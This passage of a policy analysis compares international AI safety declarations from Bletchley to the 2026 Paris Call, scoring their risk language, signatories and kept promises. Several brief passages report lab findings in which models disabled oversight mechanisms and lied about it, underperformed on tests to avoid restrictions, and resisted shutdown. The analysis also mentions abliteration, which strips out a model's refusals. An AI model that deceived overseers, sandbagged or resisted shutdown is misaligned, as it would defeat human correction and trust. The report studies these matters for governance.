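The text supports both points. The word "threshold" does not appear in it, although ministers had planned in May 2024 to identify thresholds and leaders had referred to them again only seven weeks before. Two developers could test similar models with the same method, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments. There is also no penalty for signatories that ignore their commitments, and no body to check compliance.

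The Paris Call could be defended as a first step. Companies cannot compare their models with a shared limit until they measure danger in the same way, and a common evaluation framework would let them do that. Voluntary texts rarely contain penalties, and companies might not have signed one that did. This defence would be more persuasive if the framework had a deadline, or if the signatories had named shared limits as the next step.

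Macron's announcement, which was not a reply to CeSIA, gives the host's view. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers. This describes the subjects fairly but is generous about alerts, given how weak the operative sentence is. He did not mention limits on risk.

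The Paris Call also omits two of the September requests. It does not require testing before release, and it replaces the proposed international institution with a possible "cooperation mechanism" of uncertain scope. Verification appears only as one word in a list of urgent priorities, and the Canadian copy omits that word. The November signatories made commitments, which the September leaders had not done, but they aimed for less than those leaders had requested.

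### Who signed, and when

Published counts of the signatories differ mainly because both lists stayed open.

| Date | Text | Signatories | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission president | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 22 September | Call for Control | 21 countries and the European Commission | Stanciuc |
| 25 September | Call for Control | 26 countries | Perspektif |
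| 9 November | Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society signatories | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 10 November | Paris Call | 9 states and 9 companies | Government.nl |

The Finnish announcement refers to 22 leaders from 20 countries. That total includes Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed, which was true at the launch, but France signed on 23 September.

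The Dutch list for the Paris Call gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine states. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom probably signed after the meeting, however, since the Canadian government did not list them that evening. Stanciuc's article still gave six countries and ten companies late on 10 November, hours after the Dutch list appeared. Nine states and nine companies is the better count for that date.

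The next table shows how little the two groups of states overlap.

| Signed | States |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| The Call at its launch, but not the Paris Call by 10 November | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| The Paris Call, but not the Call at its launch | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
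| Neither | China, United States |

We can conclude little from the fifteen countries in the second row, because the list for the Paris Call was still open when these copies appeared. Germany and Australia may have objected to something, or they may not have attended.

Britain had not signed the Call by 22 September, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. It did sign in November. India had not signed the Call by 22 September either, and it is not on either list for the Paris Call.

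The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are also missing from the signatories, though all four had joined the Seoul pledges. The nine companies that signed are Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Two of the leading American developers therefore accepted a text that uses the phrase "loss of control" without their government or several of their largest rivals.

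### What the G7, the UN, the United States and China said

The Paris Call credits several earlier meetings, including the G7's AI meeting in Evian, France, in June, with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". It attributes no statement about catastrophic harm or loss of control to the G7, so the reference is not evidence that G7 members had agreed on either phrase. The G7 countries also differed in which texts they signed in the autumn. Canada and France signed both, Germany signed the Call for Control, and Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call. Italy was not among the supporters of the Call in late September or on the November lists, and the United States signed neither text.

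The phrase "catastrophic harm" appeared in coverage of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July. It came from the scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, who said in a UN News interview before the meeting that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause such harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) has the phrase in its headline, where a hurried reader could mistake it for the language of governments. The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue spoke in the same interview about propaganda, coercion and countries falling behind, but neither used the phrase.

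On 23 September, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed its ambassadors on the risks, according to ABC News. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister looks back on what the article calls an unprecedented sequence at the Council. The leaders in Paris later cited the meeting too, again without attributing any wording to it. Unlike a resolution, a briefing does not commit the Council's members to a common description of the danger, so an executive's warning there cannot show that the United States and China, both permanent members, accepted that people might lose control of AI.

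China's president, Xi Jinping, said the next day at his summit with President Trump in Washington that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development is "always under human control". His words closely match the leaders' sentence in the Call, so China is probably not absent from the list because it disagrees with that principle. The White House announced a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November. The White House said both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label. That could mislead readers of later US–China texts, where the term may mean AI in general. None of the official remarks that ABC News quotes from the summit mentions catastrophic harm. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value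 AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

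## How to compare the texts, and whether the language softened

The language softened in that none of the later declarations repeats Bletchley's word "catastrophic", but three of them describe the dangers more precisely, and the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call made firmer promises. Scoring each text on several questions is better than calling it simply "weaker" or "stronger", which hides these differences.

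### The scoring rules

The table gives the rules for five questions. They apply only to a text's wording, so speeches and press releases don't count.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How grave is the harm? | None, or only everyday harm | "Serious" or "severe" harm or risk | "Catastrophic" harm or an equivalent |
| How specific is the cause? | No cause | A broad category, such as misuse, or a field, such as biotechnology | A behaviour, capability or technique that an evaluator could test for |
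| Is there a threshold? | No | Signatories mention thresholds or plan to set them | Signatories state one |
| Who must act? | Nobody, or only volunteers | A named group, through a request or a general promise | A signatory, which promises a particular safeguard |
| By when? | No date for a safety measure | A date for a hope or ambition | A date for a promise |

There is no question about penalties because all six texts would score 0.

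### The scores

| Text | Gravity | Cause | Threshold | Who | When | Total | Total with gravity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2025 Paris statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call for Control | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
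| 2026 Paris Call | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

In three years, no text has scored 2 for a threshold or a date. None states a level of danger that would require action, or commits governments to a safety measure by a set date.

### The disputed scores

The Seoul ministers get 1 for gravity because they never indicated how much damage they meant. A reader could give them 2 because they named chemical and biological weapons, which can kill on a huge scale. The Paris Call gets 1 for the same reason as Seoul. In the copy from Government.nl, its signatories wrote of "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks", but either could be purely financial. Anyone who raises one score should raise the other, since a model that evades human oversight, one of the Seoul examples, poses much the same danger as loss of control.

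The Call for Control's score of 2 for cause is also debatable. Leaders attributed the risk to rapid development, which is too broad to test for. But they also described recent behaviour by AI systems, such as getting round testing safeguards, that an evaluator could look for in a new model.

The Paris Call's score of 2 for cause is borderline. It names misuse, growing autonomy and misalignment, which are hardly more specific than the dangers governments listed at Bletchley. The higher score depends on its reference to abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals, because an evaluator can apply it to a model and test what the model will then help with.

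The Paris Call scores 2 for who must act mostly because developers promise shutdown mechanisms. Without the companies, the score would depend only on the policymakers' promise of whistleblower channels, which a strict reader might not count as a safeguard. The French group CeSIA's complaint, which Stanciuc summed up as a lack of "teeth", barely affects the scores because the table already gives the Paris Call 0 for thresholds and the other texts have no penalties either.

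The 2025 Paris statement scores its only point on the same question, for a promise to "keep addressing" risks to information integrity. A reader who thinks that promise is too small to count would score the statement 0. The New Delhi declaration could gain a point for mentioning industry-led measures, but those measures are voluntary.

Bletchley's only date is for another meeting in 2024. Bletchley gets 0 for "by when" because a meeting is not a safety measure, though a lenient reader might award 1. In the Call for Control, leaders wrote that governments and industry "must act now" and asked companies to test models before deployment. Neither sets a date by which a company should have a testing procedure, so the Call also gets 0.

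Changing these disputed scores gives the following ranges.

| Text | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 4 | 5 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 6 | 7 |
| 2025 Paris statement | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 1 |
| Call for Control | 4 | 6 |
| 2026 Paris Call | 3 | 6 |

The two low-scoring summit texts remain below the other four however the scoring disputes are resolved. The Seoul Ministerial Statement also stays in first place, though another text could tie with it. The order of the remaining three is much less certain, and a one-point difference between them means little.

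### What happens when gravity counts double

Four of the five questions reward precision or firm promises, so the method favours detailed texts over a short, grave warning. Many readers care most about whether governments acknowledged that a catastrophe is possible, and for them gravity should count for more.

If gravity counts double, Bletchley rises from fourth place to a tie for second with the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and Seoul still leads by a point. If gravity counts three times, Bletchley and Seoul tie at 8. Bletchley leads only if gravity counts four times, as much as the other questions combined, and then by 10 to 9. The two lowest texts stay where they are under any weighting of gravity because both score 0 for it.

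No formula can determine the right weight for each score. A campaigner who wants to show that governments have recognised a catastrophic risk could reasonably look only at gravity, while an official designing tests would find the scores for cause and thresholds more useful.

### Comparing texts of different kinds

The Seoul summit is the easiest place to pick the wrong text. The leaders' Seoul Declaration would score about 1, for its general statements on safety, while the ministers' text scores 6. Using the leaders' text would change the totals across the four summits from 4, 6, 1 and 0 to 4, 1, 1 and 0.

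*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) explains why the Seoul ministers' text is the better match for the Bletchley Declaration. The full group of countries signed that declaration on the first day at Bletchley, and a smaller group of leaders agreed an additional statement on the second. Seoul also had a ministers' day for the wider group and an online meeting for the smaller one. The paper counts the same 28 participants at both summits, which doesn't match the lists of signatories, but its account of the format shows that the Seoul Declaration should be compared with the leaders' additional statement from Bletchley.

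Companies' texts should be scored separately from governments'. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments would score 2 for "by when", higher than any of the six texts in the table, because companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit. Adding that score to the ministers' would make governments look more committed than they were. The same problem arises within the Paris Call, so readers should check who makes each promise.

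Comparing national policies raises similar difficulties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns that laws, strategies and voluntary guidance "cannot be treated as interchangeable". Guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a law, yet carry no penalty for ignoring it. The paper also warns that comparing only the best-known documents can hide strengths and gaps elsewhere. The same happens when a reader takes the Seoul Declaration to represent the whole summit.

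### Counting words without their context

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online reference page, includes a keyword count for four summits. The table compares some of its figures.

| Words | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris 2025 | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" or "safe" | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| "Frontier models" | 44 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| "Extinction", "x-risk" or "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

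The Paris figures match the published statement, but the Bletchley figures are far too high for the declaration alone. The declaration contains "safe" or "safety" 15 times, "risk" or "risks" 18 times (including "risk-based") and "frontier" 8 times. Sunil Abraham says the count covers "major outcome documents", so the Bletchley column may include other papers from the summit.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the two texts that ought to be compared, mention safety at about the same rate. The Seoul statement contains over 50% more mentions, but it is also longer. The count shows mentions falling by more than half between Bletchley and Seoul because it does not compare these two texts.

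Length matters more for the one-page Call for Control. It uses "risk" or "risks" five times in fewer than 250 words, while the Bletchley Declaration uses them 18 times in about 1,100, so the words are slightly more frequent in the Call.

A count also ignores what a word refers to. One of the mentions of "safety" at Seoul is in the phrase "social safety nets". At Bletchley, "security" appears as a separate word only in "food security", so a search for that word to find national security concerns would find a reference to farming and hunger. The governments' concern about cyberattacks appears only under "cybersecurity".

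Even a correct reading of a word can mislead if the reader ignores earlier texts. "Noted" is a weak verb, but it is poor evidence of a change between the Seoul Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement, because both use it about the companies' safety pledges. eTrade for all treats its use in the Paris statement as a sign that governments had lost interest in the pledges. But according to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of the Seoul Declaration, leaders used the same verb on the day the companies made them.

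The same article points out that the Paris statement uses "must" where diplomats would usually write "should". It says countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", which protects each government's freedom to choose its own policy. In the Call for Control, leaders used "must" to insist on human control of AI. Counting each "must" would make the two uses look equally strong.

### Changes of signatory and host

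A missing signature doesn't necessarily mean that a government changed its mind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement and returned for the 2025 Paris statement. China then endorsed the New Delhi declaration but neither of the autumn texts. If its signatures reflected only what the Chinese government believed about catastrophic risk, that belief would have changed three times in three years. It's much more likely that they also depended on who was invited, who else was signing and what the rest of the text contained.

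One way to reduce this problem is to follow the same governments through the series. Eighteen countries, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, signed all four texts, according to the Bletchley, Seoul and 2025 Paris lists and the copy of the New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026). These 18 accepted texts that scored 4, 6, 1 and 0, so new signatories cannot explain the whole decline.

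But the later signatures make it hard to argue that those 18 governments had stopped worrying. Eight of them signed the Call for Control at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland, and France signed two days later. Japan signed the Paris Call. So at least ten of the 18 accepted strong language about risk within nine months of endorsing a text that had none.

The host country is no better a guide to a text's score. Under President Emmanuel Macron, France hosted both the summit that produced the 2025 statement, which scores 1, and the talks that produced the 2026 Paris Call, which scores 5. His government's view of the danger may have changed in the 21 months between them, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. The subject had also changed, from AI's social and economic effects to the safety of frontier models, and there were fewer signatories.

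Texts with fewer signatories tend to score higher. The four with fewer than 30 states at publication score between 4 and 6, while the two with more than 50 score 1 and 0. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests that a core group of leading AI nations could make decisions more efficiently and achieve more tangible results. The pattern fits that suggestion, but there are only six texts, and the four with few signatories were also the ones about frontier AI. The Paris Call is also an awkward example because neither the United States nor China signed it.

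### Did states retreat from catastrophe?

In *AI Summitry* (2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa argues that governments have retreated from their early alarm about AI. She writes that AI "spooked" them in 2023, while in New Delhi they treated it mainly as an economic asset. She calls New Delhi "the culmination of a gradual shift" and adds that the declaration's playbooks and guiding principles create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

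The scores support Bologa's account of New Delhi, but the language did not soften gradually. The total rose from 4 at Bletchley to 6 at Seoul, then fell to 1 in Paris nine months later. Bologa describes Seoul as a move beyond frontier laboratories towards the use of AI across the economy. The ministers did devote much of their statement to innovation and inclusion, but they also gave the most detailed description of frontier risks in the series, which an account of steady decline leaves out.

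The 2026 Paris Call, which followed the New Delhi declaration, covers all three subjects that Bologa found missing from it. Developers committed to disclose what their models can do, signatories agreed to publish evaluation findings, and policymakers recognised a need to clarify liability. The liability provision is weak, and only nine states had signed by 10 November.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh anticipated part of this in his RUSI commentary after the 2025 Paris summit. He advised governments to pursue frontier safety through separate channels instead of trying to return it to the summits, and thought a major AI security incident might make them pay more attention to the danger. The texts of autumn 2026 followed an incident and came from outside the summit series. He also expected a narrower focus to make American agreement easier to get, but the United States signed neither text.

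The gravity scores, which run 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, are the evidence for a lasting retreat. Governments started warning of serious harm again in September 2026, but they haven't used the word "catastrophic" again. That is a loss for anyone who wants a current joint text in which states acknowledge that catastrophe is possible.

### Did they move from alarm to duties?

On a more favourable interpretation, governments replaced a vague warning with specific risks and duties. The result of the comparison depends heavily on the starting text.

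| Change in score | Gravity | Cause | Threshold | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to the 2026 Paris Call | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Seoul to the 2026 Paris Call | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The Paris Call names dangers more precisely than the Bletchley declaration and contains firmer promises. Most of the added precision dates from May 2024, when ministers in Seoul described dangerous capabilities that an evaluator could test for. The Paris Call improves on the Seoul text only on who must act, and it omits Seoul's plan for thresholds and the date.

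The duties did improve, because developers themselves signed the Paris Call. But the Paris Call sets no thresholds or dates, and outsiders need both to judge whether a company has kept its promises. For example, a developer could take three years to build a shutdown mechanism without missing a deadline.

The change was also far from continuous. Between Seoul and the Call for Control, two summits produced texts that named no specific cause of serious harm. So this interpretation fits the texts about frontier AI fairly well, but not the summit series as a whole.

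### Did they widen an agenda that was too narrow?

Supporters of the later summits often argue that governments corrected a narrow focus on extreme risk. eTrade for all credits the 2025 Paris statement with drawing attention to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls India's emphasis on health, farming, education and livelihoods "a useful corrective" to a discussion focused on existential risk or corporate competition. It says countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia were central to shaping the tone of AI governance for the first time, "if not yet the substance". The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* agrees that the New Delhi summit gave more priority to the needs of the world's majority, but says civil society groups from those countries still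 face extra barriers to taking part.

The scoring table cannot test this claim because it measures only what governments wrote about danger. A better test is whether the later texts kept the earlier subjects while adding new ones.

The agenda shifted more than it widened between Bletchley and New Delhi, gaining some subjects and losing others. The Bletchley Declaration was already broad, covering housing, employment, health, biodiversity, the Sustainable Development Goals and support for developing countries, as well as bias and privacy. The 2025 Paris statement added detail on energy and work but dropped bias, privacy and grave risks from frontier AI. The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, including skills, scientific research and access to computing resources, and only one concerns security. It mentions none of the dangers that governments named at Bletchley.

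Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, reach a similar conclusion about the summits themselves. They write that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central, even in 2023, and that organisers had since pushed them aside completely. New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, but the organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of large technology companies attended. They think India continued France's move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. Their essay openly appeals for a different kind of summit, but they care most about who holds power over AI, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as a complaint from people worried only about extinction.

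Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to a wide agenda for another reason. He feared that combining acceleration, extreme risk, diversity and social harm in one summit would confuse separate problems and produce weak results on all of them. The 2025 Paris and New Delhi texts fit that prediction, but the Call for Control suggests breadth was not the only cause. In fewer than 250 words, leaders warned of "serious risks" and also asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have included a sentence on severe harm without giving up their wider agenda.

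## Checking which promises states kept

Governments have mostly kept their promises to commission reports, set up bodies or hold meetings. Their plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, which could have led to real limits on developers, has probably lapsed.

The table covers seven promises that outsiders can check. "Kept" means the promised thing exists and appeared by the deadline, if there was one. "Lapsed" means the deadline passed or the work stopped without a result. The last column is there because a government can keep a promise by doing what it had already planned.

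| Promise | Text | Result | Verdict | Credit due to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and sustain a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | Bletchley | An interim report in 2024 and full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Kept | Some, and more to the summit itself |
| Build national policies based on risk | Bletchley | A few jurisdictions are writing safety practices into law | Partly kept | Little |
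| Support an inclusive research network | Bletchley | A network of institutes that leaves out half of the Bletchley countries | Partly kept | Some |
| Develop an international network on AI safety science | Seoul leaders' Statement of Intent | Launched in November 2024 and still active in 2026 | Kept | Much |
| Share best practices and test data, and work on testing guidelines | Seoul Ministerial Statement | First joint guidance in 2026 | Partly kept | Some |
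| Develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No thresholds in any later summit text | Probably lapsed | None |
| Start a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | 2025 Paris statement | Both exist and met their first dates in July 2026 | Kept | Little |

The 2026 Paris Call is less than a month old and sets no deadlines, so it is too early to judge.

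### The International AI Safety Report

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments said their agenda would focus on building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and "sustaining that understanding as capabilities continue to increase". In a statement on the UK Parliament website, a British minister said the declaration "committed countries" to this work, which is stronger wording than the governments had agreed.

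The main result is the International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Ministers at Seoul resolved to support future reports and looked forward to the full version before the Paris summit. The January 2025 edition met that date, the only one governments had attached to the series.

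The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN on its advisory panel. The United States is the only Bletchley country missing from the list, although researchers at American universities helped write the report.

The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments therefore share a body of evidence, which is less than a shared understanding. A minister could reject the findings without contradicting anything her country had signed.

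The 2026 edition is far more explicit about severe harm than any of the declarations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under that definition, a system that ran outside its limits for an afternoon before engineers easily stopped it would not count. According to the report, some experts think the result could be as bad as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others find such outcomes implausible.

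The experts say loss of control requires three things: a system must have the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. Ministers at Seoul had named the first two. The report also cites laboratory tests. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

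The experts nevertheless concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, because AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. They used evidence published before December 2025, which was seven months before the Hugging Face break-in. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

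A yearly report can hardly keep up with AI progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 scientists, cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about three to eight times as long between yearly editions. Governments have kept their promise to build a shared body of evidence, but they will need to update it more often to keep their promise to sustain it.

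Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit but did not mention it in the declaration, so the summit deserves more credit for it than the declaration does. The report's future depends heavily on Britain, because Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Few results in this field can be traced as directly to a summit text as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Leaders at Seoul had a "shared ambition" to develop an international network on the science of AI safety. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched one in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the network described itself as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes,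 2024).

Some of this cooperation would probably have happened anyway. The UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release from the day of the Seoul agreement, notes that the United States, Japan and Singapore already had institutes like Britain's, and that Britain and the United States had signed a cooperation agreement earlier in 2024. Those four countries might have gone on working in pairs, but the Seoul text gave them a reason to form a larger group with Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea.

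The same press release overstated what the leaders had agreed. It said the network's work "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring harms and safety incidents, but the leaders had written only that their steps "may include" these things.

The network's published work is mostly about how to test models. Members completed their first joint guidance in 2026, around the time they met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. Britain's AI Security Institute summarises it in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to:

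- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- make results comparable between evaluations
- draw out the best performance a model is capable of
- keep logs and find errors.

These details can change the result of a test. An evaluator may conclude that a model cannot help with a dangerous task when more computing time might have shown that it can. Governments would need comparable tests to apply any shared threshold, so the guidance is useful even though it sets no limits.

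It also fulfils much of the Seoul ministers' plan to collaborate on safety-testing guidelines. Their plan to share test data is harder to check because institutes have good reasons to share it privately. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive data on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

There is less evidence of progress on incidents. AISI's account of the network's work does not mention incident monitoring, and in September 2026 leaders were still calling for shared reporting of serious safety incidents.

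In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

The network's emphasis changed. In 2024, the institutes wanted to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, describes the network's purpose as measuring capabilities and building the public trust that AI adoption depends on.

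The network's new name is weak evidence that governments abandoned the work. The network still has the same ten members, including the United States, which refused to sign the Paris statement ten months before the name changed. Members also plan to give particular attention to testing AI agents, and ministers at Seoul had listed a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk.

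The network less closely matches the Bletchley promise to support an "internationally inclusive" network. Half of the 28 Bletchley countries, including China, India and Brazil, have no seat in it, either directly or through the EU. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers loss-of-control risk assessment, offers researchers one other way to coordinate, but it is a list of priorities and does not give scientists in those countries a place in the network.

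A lenient reader could still mark this promise as kept, because governments said only that they would "support" a network and defined that network broadly enough to include almost any existing collaboration.

### What happened to the thresholds

Ministers at Seoul planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. The statement from that summit contained none. Transformer pointed out that the leaked draft did not include a roadmap for developing them. The New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds either. In September 2026, leaders suggested that states should meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but did not say where any threshold should be.

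This record does not quite prove that the promise lapsed. If even a few of the governments had produced a draft or held a consultation before February 2025, the verdict would be "partly kept". That is unlikely, because the Paris statement does not mention the plan. The outcome looks worse to anyone who relied on the UK Government press release from Seoul, which made the plan sound like a firm agreement.

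Without shared thresholds, individual companies and governments have set their own. The UN's scientific panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own thresholds.

The United States government has also intervened case by case. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns about the models' cyber capabilities.

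These interventions may have been more effective than a line in a summit text, since they changed who could use a powerful model. They still don't fulfil the Seoul plan, because one government made the decisions and another government with the same worry would have no agreed level of danger to cite.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Paris signatories supported a new UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly established both in 2025 through Resolution 79/325.

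The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report that year.

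The Paris statement deserves little credit for the two UN bodies. At most, it helped keep up support for something the UN was already preparing. In the draft that Transformer published, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start both bodies, "as outlined in the Global Digital Compact", an earlier UN agreement, so governments were repeating a promise. Leaders at Seoul had already welcomed the talks on the Compact in May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of their declaration. The American and British refusals to sign in Paris did not stop the plan, because the General Assembly acted by consensus.

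The panel has since warned of severe harm in stronger terms than any declaration after Bletchley. It found that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples include private individuals with little skill using AI to misuse biotechnology. It also reported that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions so that they would not be shut down.

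Two scientists from China and two from the United States sit on the panel, but its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's warning is therefore evidence of what scientists from rival powers can agree on, and no government has to accept it.

The panel's findings are also less independent of the International AI Safety Report than they may seem. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to both. The overlap has a practical benefit, because the report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to complement the panel's work. The Paris signatories had asked for this kind of coordination in their call for "avoiding duplication".

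Governments at the Dialogue did not specifically address the warning. EJIL: Talk! examined their statements and found very little about a forum for preventing AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. Access to AI technology was the most common theme and the one the scholars thought could lead to commitments.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a similarly general outcome. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that any future agreement must prioritise safety, but he stressed the safety of children. Governments kept their promise to start a dialogue, but that promise did not require them to discuss catastrophic harm.

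### National laws and borrowed wording

At Bletchley, governments also said they would focus on building risk-based national policies. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The Bletchley declaration did little to produce the laws that exist. The European Commission was already trying to make the declaration fit its own AI law while governments were negotiating the text. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it is a US state and did not sign the declaration.

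States could also follow through by adopting the summits' description of harm in a law or policy, which would give "serious, even catastrophic, harm" or "severe risks" some legal or administrative effect. Similar wording is poor evidence of this, since British officials, for instance, also use "catastrophic" in the national risk register. A document should count as borrowing only if it quotes the declaration or names it as a source.

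Two documents that meet this test do not repeat the harm wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains its focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". It also lists the declaration's concerns about misuse, control and cybersecurity, but omits the sentence about catastrophe. The institutes' mission statement cites the Seoul Statement of Intent, which contains no harm clause. Neither the report nor the mission statement is a law or a government policy.

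The EU's AI Act addresses similar risks but fails the test. It applies its own term, "systemic risk", to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A company's duties in Europe depend on that definition, regardless of what its home government signed at Bletchley or Seoul.
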